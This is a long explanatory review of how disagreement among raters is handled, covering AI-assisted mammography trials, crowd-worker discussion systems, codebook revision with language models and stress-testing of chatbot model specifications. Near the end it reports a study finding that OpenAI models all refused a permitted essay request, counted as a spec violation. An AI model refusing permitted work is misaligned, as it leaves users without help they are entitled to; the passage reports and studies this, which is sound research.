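In the Swedish MASAI screening trial, an AI model gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The model also supported the radiologists in detecting suspicious findings. When only one radiologist reads a scan, there is no second human opinion that could differ. As in the prediction of disputes over retinal photographs, a model selects the images in advance, but it selects them for predicted risk rather than predicted disagreement. An obvious tumour should get a high risk score even though radiologists would agree about it.

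*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the trial's main result. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

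The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one. The rate was 12% lower with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18 (*p* = 0.41), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did, but it did not establish a decrease.

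These two results can be reconciled because sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. If screening finds more cancers, sensitivity rises even when the number of interval cancers stays the same. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* that the trial's detection rate was 29% higher with AI, so most of the gain in sensitivity came from extra cancers found at screening. Some of these would otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might have grown too slowly to cause harm.

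Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less screen reading. The lighter workload and the safety result make a good case for the arrangement, though the trial's results don't separate the effects of the risk score and the detection support. The trial also tested only one way of using AI, in one country's programme. When Ciurescu and colleagues pooled it with two other prospective trials, the estimated gain in detection fell to 13%, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer cancers detected to 55% more.

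### When the AI flags a cancer and the radiologist does not

A simpler design replaces the second radiologist with an AI model and keeps human arbitration. Warren and colleagues tested it with a Google model on past mammograms from the two London centres. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases under the centres' usual rules. Some cases had been read by two humans and the rest by a human and the AI. Most of the scans dated from 2016, so the researchers knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer in the following 39 months.

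After arbitration, the two arrangements performed about equally. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI as second reader and 48.0% with two people, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. Sensitivity was this low because the count included 371 cancers that the original screening did not find and that were discovered later. With the AI as second reader, 124 of these cancers reached arbitration because at least one reader had flagged them, compared with 51 with two people, but the number the arbitrators recalled rose only from 21 to 31.

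The arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls, 80 of them for these late cancers. They also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, about 25 for each cancer they dismissed. The researchers knew the tumour's location in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who looked there and saw healthy tissue had good reason to dismiss the recall. The clearest failures of arbitration are the 24 cases in which the AI had marked only the cancer.

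Earlier mammograms probably contributed. Three quarters of the 93 women had one for comparison, while half of all the cases that went to arbitration with the AI did. Readers knew that the AI did not use these older images, and they may have dismissed a spot that had not changed in three years. Warren and colleagues suggest giving the AI access to earlier scans, reducing its superfluous marks and displaying its confidence in each mark. Displaying confidence could help arbitrators tell a strong flag from a weak one, since the software showed them only a box around the suspicious area.

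*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, describes a similar reluctance in routine screening in Sweden. Two radiologists and an AI model each read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a consensus panel discussed every scan that any of them had flagged. The panel recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged by only the AI. Yet 22% of the women recalled after only the AI flagged them had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after only one radiologist did.

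This does not prove that the panel dismissed too many of the AI's flags, because a panel that recalls only the most suspicious cases will find cancer in a larger share of them. It is fairer to count all the flags. The panel found 19 cancers among 1,886 AI flags and nine among 1,858 from single radiologists, so the AI's flags were at least as valuable, even though the panel acted on them a third as often. When both radiologists had flagged a scan and the AI had not, only nine of the 360 recalled women had cancer, compared with 61 of 244 when the AI and one radiologist had flagged it. Agreement between the AI and a radiologist was therefore much stronger evidence of cancer than agreement between two radiologists, who may be misled by the same harmless features.

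AI can also review scans after the human readers have finished. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) followed 10,889 women in Scotland. When the AI recommended a recall and routine double reading did not, the scan went to an additional review. Reviewers examined 1,345 such scans, recalled 55 of the women (4.1%), and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 from routine screening. Arbitrators had already dismissed four of the 11. The other seven had gone through double reading without arbitration, so reviewing scans only when human readers disagreed would have missed them.

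Of the extra reviews, 63% took no more than 30 seconds. In just over half of the dismissals, the reviewers' reason was that nothing had changed since an earlier mammogram. Short reviews make the system practical, but they would also make it easy to dismiss a correct flag. De Vries and colleagues do not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to show how often reviewers did so.

The order of reading may matter too. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist made the final decision after seeing either another radiologist's reading or an AI's. Final sensitivity was 90.7% when the first reader was human and 85.2% when it was the AI, although human and AI first readers had found almost the same share of cancers on their own. The AI gave many more false alarms, which may have made the second readers too ready to reject its flags.

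Using AI as the second reader also moves some of the work to arbitration. In the London study, arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that reviewed only disagreements and by 22% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time still falls by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. However, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that halving the screen reading in Norway would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' overall workload, because a mammogram takes 30 to 60 seconds to read and radiologists have many other duties.

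### Checking the arbitrators against later cancers

The Cancer Registry of Norway keeps each radiologist's score, the panel's decision and any later diagnosis. Martiniussen and colleagues used these records to check what happened to the 30,242 women whose scans the panel discussed and dismissed, including some whom both radiologists had flagged. Interval cancers appeared in 117 of them, and the next screening found cancer in another 277. Compared with women whom both radiologists had cleared, and after adjustment for age and screening history, their odds were 2.4 times as high for an interval cancer and 2.8 times as high for a cancer at the next screening.

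The original flag was therefore still informative after the panel rejected it. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest an extra mammogram after one year for women in this group, which would use the disagreement without overturning the panel's decision. A developer can similarly store the original votes with each adjudicated label and recheck those examples later.

The same records also show why the panel dismisses so many women. If it had recalled all 30,242, the programme would have found at most 394 of these later cancers earlier, or one for every 77 extra recalls. The programme found one cancer for every six or seven women the panel did recall. Arbitration could not have caught most of the later cancers, because both radiologists had cleared the women. They had cleared 735 women who developed interval cancers and 1,650 who had cancer at the next screening, in total six times as many as the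 panel had dismissed.

A later cancer does not prove that anyone made a mistake, because it may have been invisible at the time or grown in the other breast. Martiniussen and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which radiologists who knew about the later diagnosis could see 20% to 25% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. The "truth" in these studies also comes from pathologists, whose disagreements Elmore and colleagues measured. They relied on a panel as the reference standard for the biopsies, rather than on the patient's later health, because removing the tissue and treating the patient changes the course of the disease.

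Outcomes also take years to arrive. Swedish researchers found that panels favoured radiologists' flags over those from the AI, and they plan to count the interval cancers among the women the panels dismissed, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. That count could show whether the panels were too sceptical of the AI. A team that labels online comments has no such outcome to wait for. If a senior reviewer decides that "Nice to see you finally learned to read" is not harassment, the team can check the decision only by asking more people.

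## Crowd workers who argue about disputed labels

Teams that label online comments usually rely on crowd workers, who do short tasks for a few cents each on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most of these workers have no special training, and none has the seniority to settle a dispute. Arguing could still help if one worker has noticed a rule or phrase that the others overlooked, but a worker who is wrong could also persuade the others.

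### Assess, justify, reconsider

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) built a system that passes written arguments between workers who are never online together. They tested it on a seemingly easy question, whether a sentence shows that a certain person lived in a certain place. Under the guidelines, holding national office counts as evidence, but visiting or working in the place does not. Workers may use only the information in the sentence. One example is a complaint that Bush and "his secretary of state" have little interest in compromise proposals from the United States. Many workers would say this doesn't show that Bush lived in the United States, but the correct answer is that it does, because someone with a secretary of state holds national office.

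The system combines three small tasks. In Assess, a worker answers yes or no. In Justify, the worker writes down a reason. In Reconsider, the worker reads an argument for the opposite answer and then keeps or changes their answer.

The first worker on each sentence gives an answer and a justification straight away. Later workers who agree only have to answer, so an undisputed sentence produces just one unnecessary justification. The first worker to disagree also writes a justification, then reads the first worker's argument and reconsiders. If this worker changes sides, the system discards the dissenting argument because its author no longer believes it. After that, the system shows each stored argument to any worker whose answer conflicts with it.

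Drapeau and colleagues considered asking workers for reasons only after a disagreement. This is cheaper when most items are easy, but the early workers have left before there is an argument to show them. For example, if five workers answer yes, yes, no, no and yes in turn, three of them get to reconsider under the system's actual rule, but only the last would if the system waited for a disagreement.

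On 20 difficult sentences, MicroTalk's final labels were right 84% of the time. At the same cost, a Dawid-Skene-type statistical model reached 64% and a majority vote 58%. Extra votes stopped helping after three or four workers because the majority was often wrong. These figures come from a simulation that repeatedly drew workers in random order from 37 people who had used MicroTalk and 68 who had only answered. The budget covered the three tasks but not worker training and screening.

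The choice of sentences is a bigger limitation, because the right answer to all 20 was yes. Anything that made workers more likely to say yes would have raised accuracy, even if it didn't improve their judgement. The experiment also can't show whether arguments would correct workers who wrongly say yes.

In a separate experiment on ten of the sentences, 51 workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, and 116 workers who did all three tasks were right 71% of the time. The second group had already reached 66% before reading any counterargument. More than half of the gain may have come from writing a reason, although Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that weaker workers had dropped out. A developer could try asking for reasons first, since that requires no exchange between workers.

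### Bad arguments that persuade

In an early prototype, bad arguments moved almost as many workers away from right answers as good arguments moved towards them. Drapeau and colleagues then looked for workers who could tell good arguments from bad ones. Screening workers with questions from the American law school admission test gave inconsistent results. Choosing people who wrote long justifications worked, but might not carry over to other tasks. The team settled on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses the length of a text's words and sentences to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs.

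Each worker had justified five answers during training. Drapeau and colleagues called workers "discerning" if at least four of their justifications were more complex than the median. These workers were right 63% of the time at first and 78% after reconsidering, compared with 71% for all workers after reconsidering. Their first answers were about as accurate as those of workers overall, so the test seems to have selected people who responded better to arguments. The test is crude, because a long-winded bad argument can pass it.

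The researchers also wrote some of the arguments. Workers who read these better-written arguments changed their answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers. The share of changes that ended in the right answer was about the same for both.

### Live argument between two workers

A stored argument can't be tailored to each reader's particular mistake, so Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, paired workers who had given opposite answers and let them argue in a live chat. They first trained the workers to apply the rules and recognise a good justification. They also gave each rule a short name so that workers could cite it quickly when arguing with a partner.

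On MicroTalk's 20 sentences and three similar ones, live discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also rebuilt MicroTalk and ran it with 12 workers, whose accuracy rose by 6.8 points (*p* = 0.014 for the difference). They tried MicroTalk's readability filter in a pilot, but it had little effect and excluded many workers. Good training seems a safer way to get sensible arguments than a formula that measures how complex the prose is.

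Chen and colleagues also tested a word puzzle based on the board game Codenames. Workers had to find the word related to at least one positive clue and no negative clues. In a simple example, the positive clues are "suit" and "tie", the negative clues are "corporation" and "speed", and the candidates are "business", "card" and "knot". "Business" is too close to "corporation", and a knot is a unit of speed, which leaves "card". Among twelve workers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion.

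The conditions in this study were close to ideal for argument. The researchers built each puzzle to have one defensible answer, which a partner could check once someone explained it. Workers also earned a bonus if they held the right answer at the end. The study had no comparison group that tried the puzzles again without discussion.

Each live discussion of the sentences took 225 seconds of a worker's time, including some time waiting for the partner to reply. Reading and reconsidering a stored argument took 14 seconds. Chen and colleagues suggest that for ordinary training data, a developer may do better to buy more labels and accept some noise. They would reserve discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions, similar to how Krause and colleagues used it for retinal images.

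### Which disputes discussion can settle

MicroTalk and Cicero both assume that every question has a right answer. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, wanted to know when discussion ends a dispute and when it doesn't. Their main experiment had 316 workers and four stages, which started an hour apart:

1. Each worker labelled ten texts alone and highlighted the words that supported each label. The software then formed groups of three, with one dissenter on each disputed text.
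2. The group met in a text chat, where each member posted at least one comment explaining their label.
3. Each member posted again and then privately chose a final answer, which could be either of the two labels or "irresolvable".
4. The members saw each other's final answers and explained why the dispute had or had not ended.

Workers with few disputes got extra labelling tasks, so agreeing early did not save them any work.

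In one task, workers judged whether 40 Amazon product reviews, on which earlier raters had split 3–2, were sarcastic. The other task was more objective. It used 40 sentences like MicroTalk's, and 25 of them had known answers. On these 25, workers' labels were more accurate after discussion, as measured by the F1 score, which penalises both missed relations and false ones.

Two smaller groups tried simpler alternatives to discussion. In one, 24 workers looked at the texts again without any new information. In the other, 26 workers also saw who had agreed and disagreed with them. Neither group improved detectably, and both scored significantly lower than the workers who had held discussions. Workers seem to have needed to hear the reasons for a disagreement, not just learn that it existed, although a modest benefit from the simpler methods could easily go undetected in groups this small. The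 scoring also excluded final answers of "irresolvable", so scores could have risen partly because workers gave that answer for sentences they would otherwise have got wrong.

A dispute counted as resolved only if all the remaining members of a group chose the same label. With other factors held equal, the odds of resolution were about an eighth as high when every member blamed the disagreement on subjectivity as when no member did. The odds were a little under a quarter as high when every member blamed fuzzy definitions, and the same was true for contradictory evidence in the text. However, workers gave these reasons after the discussion, and a group may call a case subjective because it has just failed to agree. A developer therefore can't assume that the same answers would predict failure if workers gave them in advance. Sarcasm disputes were no less likely to end in agreement than disputes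 about the more objective sentences.

Discussions in which all members wrote similar amounts were less likely to end in agreement, and when they did, the agreed answer was less likely to be right. Equal participation may not be the cause, since word counts can also result from how a dispute goes. If one worker cites the relevant rule and the others accept it in a few words, the discussion is short and lopsided, while two workers who keep repeating opposite views write about the same amount. Groups that had shrunk to one worker on each side agreed more often than groups with a 2–1 split.

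More time or a clearer definition of sarcasm might have settled some of the disputes that groups left open in this experiment. Some groups barely talked, and workers complained of one-word replies.

### Did the majority prevail?

Schaekermann and colleagues also concluded that their design discouraged groupthink, the tendency to go along with the majority. Among 136 groups that started with a 2–1 split, the number that ended with the majority's label did not differ significantly from the number that did not (*p* = 0.44).

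A non-significant result can't show that groupthink was absent. The published test statistic corresponds to a split of 73 to 63, but it doesn't show which outcome was more common. Allowing for either possibility, the data are compatible with the majority prevailing in 38% to 62% of such groups.

Even an exact tie would prove little, because the second category combines groups that adopted the dissenter's label with groups that never agreed. Suppose 68 groups had followed the majority, eight had followed the dissenter and 60 had stayed divided. The test would have shown an even split, although dissenters rarely persuaded their groups. There is also no reason to expect groups that think for themselves to follow the majority 50% of the time, since they should follow it whenever it is right. A better test would compare how often majorities prevail when they are right and when they are wrong,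 or compare groups with and without the "irresolvable" option.

The incentives were also mixed. The private final answers and the third option made it easier to keep disagreeing, but the researchers paid a 50-cent bonus only if everyone in the group gave the correct answer, so a dissenter who expected to be outvoted had a reason to give in.

People may not use the option to leave a dispute open even when they have it. In the case study *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues asked three sleep technologists to discuss 30 half-minute recordings that they had assigned to different stages of sleep. They talked face to face with no time limit and could declare any case irresolvable, but they agreed on all 30. Their decisions matched the original majority with a kappa of only 0.54, so they were not simply counting votes. Yet one technologist's first labels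 agreed with the final decisions no better than chance (kappa 0.02), while the other two had kappas of 0.63 and 0.50. The discussion may have corrected this person's mistakes, or the other two may have persisted until this person gave up a valid objection.

### Crowd workers assisted by AI

Live discussion is hard to organise, and about a fifth of the workers in the 2018 experiment left before the last stage. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human opponent with a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, which was instructed to question a worker's reasoning without bringing in outside knowledge. Each of 133 workers discussed with the model one sarcasm item and one relation item from the 2018 experiment, and could then change their labels.

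On the relation sentences with known answers, 64.8% of the final labels were right, compared with 48.9% in the 2018 data, although the two groups had started at about the same level. By this count, more than half of the 2018 labels were still wrong after discussion, despite the improvement that Schaekermann and colleagues found. On the sarcasm items, the share of workers who changed their labels did not differ significantly between the two groups.

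The comparison is suggestive, but Khadar and colleagues did not randomly assign workers to a human or a model. They recruited their workers from a different website seven years later, and the 64.8% is based on 71 labels. More than three quarters of the changes on the relation task were from yes to no. A model whose questions made people more doubtful could produce that pattern, and it would help or hurt depending on how many of the right answers were no. The main practical saving is in scheduling. Workers spent about 15 minutes labelling and discussing two items, while the 2018 workers spent about an hour on ten or more.

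Showing workers a model's answer can instead move them towards it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested model-suggested labels for texts with several plausible readings in an experiment with 350 crowd workers. The suggestions made workers more confident but not faster. On one dataset, with a rule that accepted any label chosen by three of five workers, the crowd accepted 81% to 87% of GPT-4's suggestions, far more than when workers had not seen them. Such agreement could keep disputes from reaching a discussion, as could the model-proposed labels that Munir and colleagues describe.

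Some people resist suggestions better than others. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports on annotators who checked AI-generated labels on tables of emissions data. Those with a more negative attitude to AI changed more labels, including some correct ones, but were more accurate overall. More than half of the annotators skipped the attitude survey, and they were about as accurate as those who liked AI most.

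Language models may also help find texts that people will dispute. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowd workers agreed with other human annotators less often than language models did. The crowd workers' disagreement score, calculated with the formula Raghu and colleagues used for retinal images, was 14 points higher on texts where the models agreed least than on texts where the models agreed most. A developer could have several models label everything and collect extra human labels where the models disagree.

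### Separating unclear items from divisive ones

Discussion can't supply a fact that nobody in the group has, so Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, devised a way to tell uncertainty about an item from real disagreement. Each worker marks a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single rating. A wide range means the worker finds the item ambiguous, while narrow ranges in different places mean that workers are fairly sure but disagree.

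The ambiguity score is the average width of the workers' ranges. The disagreement score is the share of one worker's range that another worker's range would cover by chance, minus the share it actually covers, averaged over the workers. Suppose two workers rate the toxicity of "Nice to see you finally learned to read" on a scale from 0 to 1. If one marks 0.1 to 0.3 and the other 0.7 to 0.9, ambiguity is 0.2. Disagreement is also 0.2, because the ranges don't overlap, while a range of that width would cover 0.2 of the other by chance. If both mark 0.1 to 0.9, ambiguity rises to 0.8 and disagreement falls to −0.2.

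Items with a high ambiguity score get more context, such as the comment that a reply answers. Items with a high disagreement score go to a small group that discusses them and writes a new guideline. Chen and Zhang tested both remedies on 50 word pairs, which workers rated for similarity, and 50 Wikipedia discussion comments, which they rated for toxicity. New workers then rated the same items with the added context or the new guidelines.

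| | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ambiguity after adding context (most ambiguous 10% of items) | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Fall in disagreement after adding guidelines (most disputed 10% of items) | 22.2% | 11.2% |

The most extreme 10% is only five items in each task. Items picked for extreme scores also tend to look less extreme when measured again. That can't easily explain the whole effect, because context significantly reduced ambiguity in the most ambiguous items while guidelines did not, and only guidelines significantly reduced disagreement about the most disputed ones.

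Neither remedy worked well when Chen and Zhang applied it to everything. Context reduced average ambiguity, but average disagreement rose by 2.1% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments, neither significantly. The new guidelines had no significant overall effect. In a simulation that gave only the worst items their matching remedies, average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly. This supports using discussion selectively, though it doesn't yet show that the sorting procedure improves a whole dataset. The scores also measure workers' uncertainty, not their accuracy. The pair "bank" and "money" became more ambiguous after workers saw an example sentence about a river bank, and their greater uncertainty was justified.

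The people who benefited from the discussions had not taken part in them and saw only the resulting guidelines. One guideline was that demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic. This guideline could help raters label the remark about learning to read, but only if they agree that the remark is condescending.

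## Rewriting the instructions where raters disagree

A guideline like the one about condescending remarks applies to every similar comment, including those not yet labelled. The retina specialists found gaps in their definitions in passing, while arguing about individual photographs. A developer can also look for gaps deliberately, by searching for groups of disputes that share a cause.

### Collecting the disputes before writing the rule

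Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out in *Revolt* that complete guidelines are hard to write even for concepts that seem simple. When the guidelines leave a question open, screening workers or checking for sloppy work doesn't help, and may lead a developer to reject honest answers.

The Revolt system lets crowd workers label items without detailed guidelines and treats disagreement as a sign that a concept is ambiguous. It groups related disputed items, and the developer decides afterwards how to label each group. In a set of online comments, one group might contain sarcastic insults and another might contain friends teasing each other. A developer who wants a strict filter could label both groups as harassment, while another could label only the insults that way. Revolt costs more than ordinary labelling at first, but a developer who later changes the definition doesn't have to collect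 new labels.

The main advantage of rewriting the instructions where raters disagree is that the developer sees the awkward cases before choosing a rule. Few people writing instructions for a harassment filter would think of every kind of joke in advance.

### Three ways to ask experts for a rule

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used language models instead of crowd workers to look for gaps. In the online mathematics tutoring project they worked with, two education experts spent six months labelling what tutors said. The experts met every week to discuss their disagreements and revise the codebook, the document that defines each label and explains when to use it. The codebook has 29 labels for tutoring moves, such as giving a hint or an example, and utterances that fit none of them count as "none".

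The researchers went back to the experts' early codebook from January 2026 and had six models from different companies use it to label 6,595 tutor utterances that the experts had never seen. They measured disagreement on each utterance by vote entropy, divided by its maximum for six votes so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. A 5–1 split scores 0.25, a 3–3 split scores 0.39, and six different answers score 1. To find the definitions that caused the most disagreement, they averaged these scores for each label, giving more weight to utterances on which more models chose it. The label "revoicing" scored highest, at 0.64, and "restating", which sounds like nearly the same thing, was also among the top four.

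In a preliminary test, He and colleagues asked models to imitate each expert, using material such as the expert's doctoral thesis. This changed the labels less than switching to another company's model did.

The experts then gave feedback in three ways, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote or revised the codebook entries:

- The model proposed new entries based on the disputed utterances, and the experts accepted, rejected or edited the proposals for 12 labels.
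- The model looked for recurring ambiguities and wrote six questions about each of 12 other labels, such as where the label ends and a similar one begins. The experts answered without seeing the utterances.
- Each expert labelled 60 disputed utterances and wrote down a reason for every choice, without seeing the models' votes. The model turned these reasons into rules.

To compare the resulting codebooks, the researchers had the six models apply each one to 4,032 other utterances. They combined the six votes by eight methods and averaged the results. The correct answers were the labels the experts had agreed on during their six months of work. The F1 scores in the table cover the ten labels on which the models disagreed most.

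| Codebook | Accuracy of the models' labels | F1 on the most disputed labels | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early codebook | 53.4% | 0.295 | – |
| Revised by the model alone | 53.1% | 0.323 | None |
| Experts edit proposed entries (better of two versions) | 53.7% | 0.346 | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answer questions (best of four versions) | 60.5% | 0.526 | 3.0 hours |
| Experts label disputed cases with reasons | 64.9% | 0.568 | 2.8 hours |
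| Experts' own codebook after six months | 57.8% | 0.429 | About 300 hours for the whole project |

The disputes showed where the codebook was unclear, but the model could not resolve them on its own. When an utterance falls between two labels, someone has to choose one, and a model without guidance can only guess what the experts would want. Two established methods for improving prompts automatically lowered accuracy in an earlier test, from 55.0% to 51.2% and 48.7%. Asking experts to edit the model's guesses hardly helped either. Experts can easily approve a plausible rule without making the decision that labelling an utterance requires.

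Both experts gave questions about rules full marks for drawing attention to distinctions they had not considered, even though both had helped write the codebook. They also gave the questions the maximum score of 7 for mental effort, compared with an average of 3.5 for labelling with reasons. A team could use such questions early in a project, when it has few labels and is still deciding what to measure.

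### Can three hours replace six months?

He and colleagues say their approach can shorten months of codebook revision to days. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the experts took part after finishing the six-month project, on which each had spent about 300 hours by their own rough estimate. They wrote their reasons in under three hours, but they drew on what they had learned from the project, and a new team might write worse ones. Both experts also labelled with reasons last, after the editing and the questions, and one said their understanding of the labels grew along the way.

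The scoring may have disadvantaged the experts' final codebook. The experts never changed a label once they had agreed on it, even if they later changed the rule. If they narrowed the definition of a hint in May, for example, a model using the July codebook would apply the narrower definition to an utterance from February and be marked wrong. The size of this effect is unknown, so the 7.1-point lead of labelling with reasons over the final codebook is uncertain. The 11.5-point gain over the early codebook is less exposed to this problem and is probably the more useful figure.

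Part of the lead may also come from the wording, because models may follow another model's wording more easily. The experts wrote their codebook, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the entries for the other methods. Having the model rewrite the final codebook without changing its rules would have tested this. The study also doesn't show whether human raters would do better with the new version.

The experiment also did not compare explaining disputed utterances with explaining randomly chosen ones. Explaining 120 random utterances might have helped almost as much, although this seems unlikely for the most disputed labels, where the early codebook did worst and the gains were largest. The evidence also comes from only one dataset and two people. Even with the best codebook, the models were wrong about more than a third of the utterances, so other checks would still be necessary.

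### Testing a chatbot's written principles

Companies that train chatbots write similar instructions, called model specifications, on a much larger scale. These documents describe how a model should behave, with principles such as assuming that users have good intentions. Developers use them to train models directly and to guide the people who judge the models' answers, so one ambiguous sentence can affect a great many labels.

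Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for such ambiguities by putting principles in conflict. They started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models took random pairs of these values and wrote requests that made both hard to satisfy, along with versions in which the user clearly favours one side, since a neutral question rarely puts much pressure on a model. This produced more than 300,000 distinct scenarios, and twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to them.

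In one scenario, an internet provider that serves wealthy cities and poor rural areas asks whether to charge poorer communities less. This sets social equity against business effectiveness. Zhang and colleagues report strong arguments for fairer prices from Claude Opus 4 and an emphasis on profitability from GPT-4.1.

To measure such differences, a Claude model wrote a scale for each value in each scenario, describing answers from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). It then matched every answer to a point on the scale. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores on each of the two values, whichever is larger. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 2 on equity and six score 5. A score that high requires at least two models to be three or more points apart. More than 70,000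 scenarios showed disagreement this high.

The twelve models come from companies that train on different principles, so disagreement among them doesn't reveal a fault in any one document. Zhang and colleagues therefore also examined five OpenAI models, which share OpenAI's published Model Spec. Three AI graders from different companies read the Model Spec and judged whether each answer complied with it. By majority vote, all five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most and 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Answers that the graders found ambiguous counted as failures.

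Disagreement among models is a reason to reread the relevant principle, but it doesn't prove that the principle is defective. The best argument for treating a case as a fault in the Model Spec is that five very different answers all break the rules, since there may then be no answer that satisfies them. Such cases were more common when the models disagreed, but so were failures in general. In a random sample of scenarios, at least one model failed 23.9% of the time and all five failed 1.1% of the time. In a sample where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, the figures were 82.1% and 5.1%. Among scenarios with any failure, the share in which all five failed thus rose only from about 5% to 6%. In most of the disputed scenarios, at least one model gave an acceptable answer.

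Models could also diverge for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues note that models differ in their pretraining data and in other parts of their training. They also acknowledge that their list of values came from Claude and that Claude models did most of the judging. Because the scenarios were designed to create conflicts, the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users run into such conflicts.

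### One principle, several readings

The pricing question illustrates an ambiguous principle in OpenAI's Model Spec, which told models to "assume an objective point of view". In Zhang and colleagues' example, one answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and their analysis counts both as violations. An objective answer could present the arguments without choosing between them, or it could take the company's goal as given and recommend the price that best serves it. Both readings are defensible, and a rater trained on one would mark down answers that follow the other.

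The graders had the same difficulty. They judged 5,000 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 found problems in 48.1% of them, compared with 35.5% for OpenAI's o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The o3 grader accepted the answer because it contained no false statements. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it because leaving out well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. A clearer rule could specify whether an omission the user requested counts as an inaccuracy.

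This moderate agreement also weakens the earlier comparison between disagreement and violations, since the graders decided by majority vote what counted as a violation. If one grader's objection had been enough, all five models would have failed in 49.4% of the most disputed scenarios instead of 9.7%.

A search for disagreement misses problems with the instructions when the models all respond the same way. For example, all of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation, because the Model Spec asked models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion and gave a tobacco company's business plan as an example of a request to fulfil without moralising. The document's principles on factual accuracy arguably support the refusal, but the rules need clarifying either way.

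### How OpenAI has revised its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company proposed and adopted changes to its published Model Spec after finding disagreement. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read several prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The rankings differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

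Researchers and a reasoning model separately turned these gaps into proposals. They called a proposal a clarification if the participants' preference already fitted the principles but the wording allowed another reading, and a change of principle if the preference contradicted a principle. OpenAI adopted some proposals for its next release, postponed some and rejected others. Its reviewers also considered risks that a ranking of individual answers can't reveal, such as large-scale political persuasion.

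The disagreement here was between the public and the Model Spec, not among raters. OpenAI focused on the preferences participants shared and left disagreements among them for later research. It also did not ask participants whether the proposed wording captured what they meant. Some of the disagreement with the Model Spec could have come from the model that applied it, since another model might have applied the same text differently.

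OpenAI's more recent *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a process closer to the one that Revolt and the tutoring study use. It lists "ambiguities where different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior" among the problems in development and testing that regularly lead to revisions. It doesn't trace any particular revision to such an ambiguity, so it's unclear how often disagreement among raters has changed the Model Spec.

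### Rules that conflict or conceal a choice

Each new rule can conflict with existing ones. Ten principles form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the document. For instance, when a user asks for information that is useful for research but could also cause harm, the principle of assuming good intentions may favor answering, while safety restrictions may favor refusing. Zhang and colleagues found many disputes of this kind.

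OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority, so that a hard safety rule overrides a user's request. This settles conflicts between levels, but principles on the same level can still clash. OpenAI therefore tries to name likely conflicts and give worked examples of borderline cases. For example, it notes that the rule against lying can conflict with the rule about being warm, and explains that a model should be polite but should not tell white lies. This makes a document longer, but it is probably more useful than adding another general principle that raters must weigh against the rest.

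A clear rule can also hide a choice about values. If condescending comments count as harassment under the guidelines, a rater who considers mockery a normal part of argument has to apply the rule anyway. Kappa will rise because the raters understood the instruction, but nobody will have changed their mind, and the data will no longer show the dissent.

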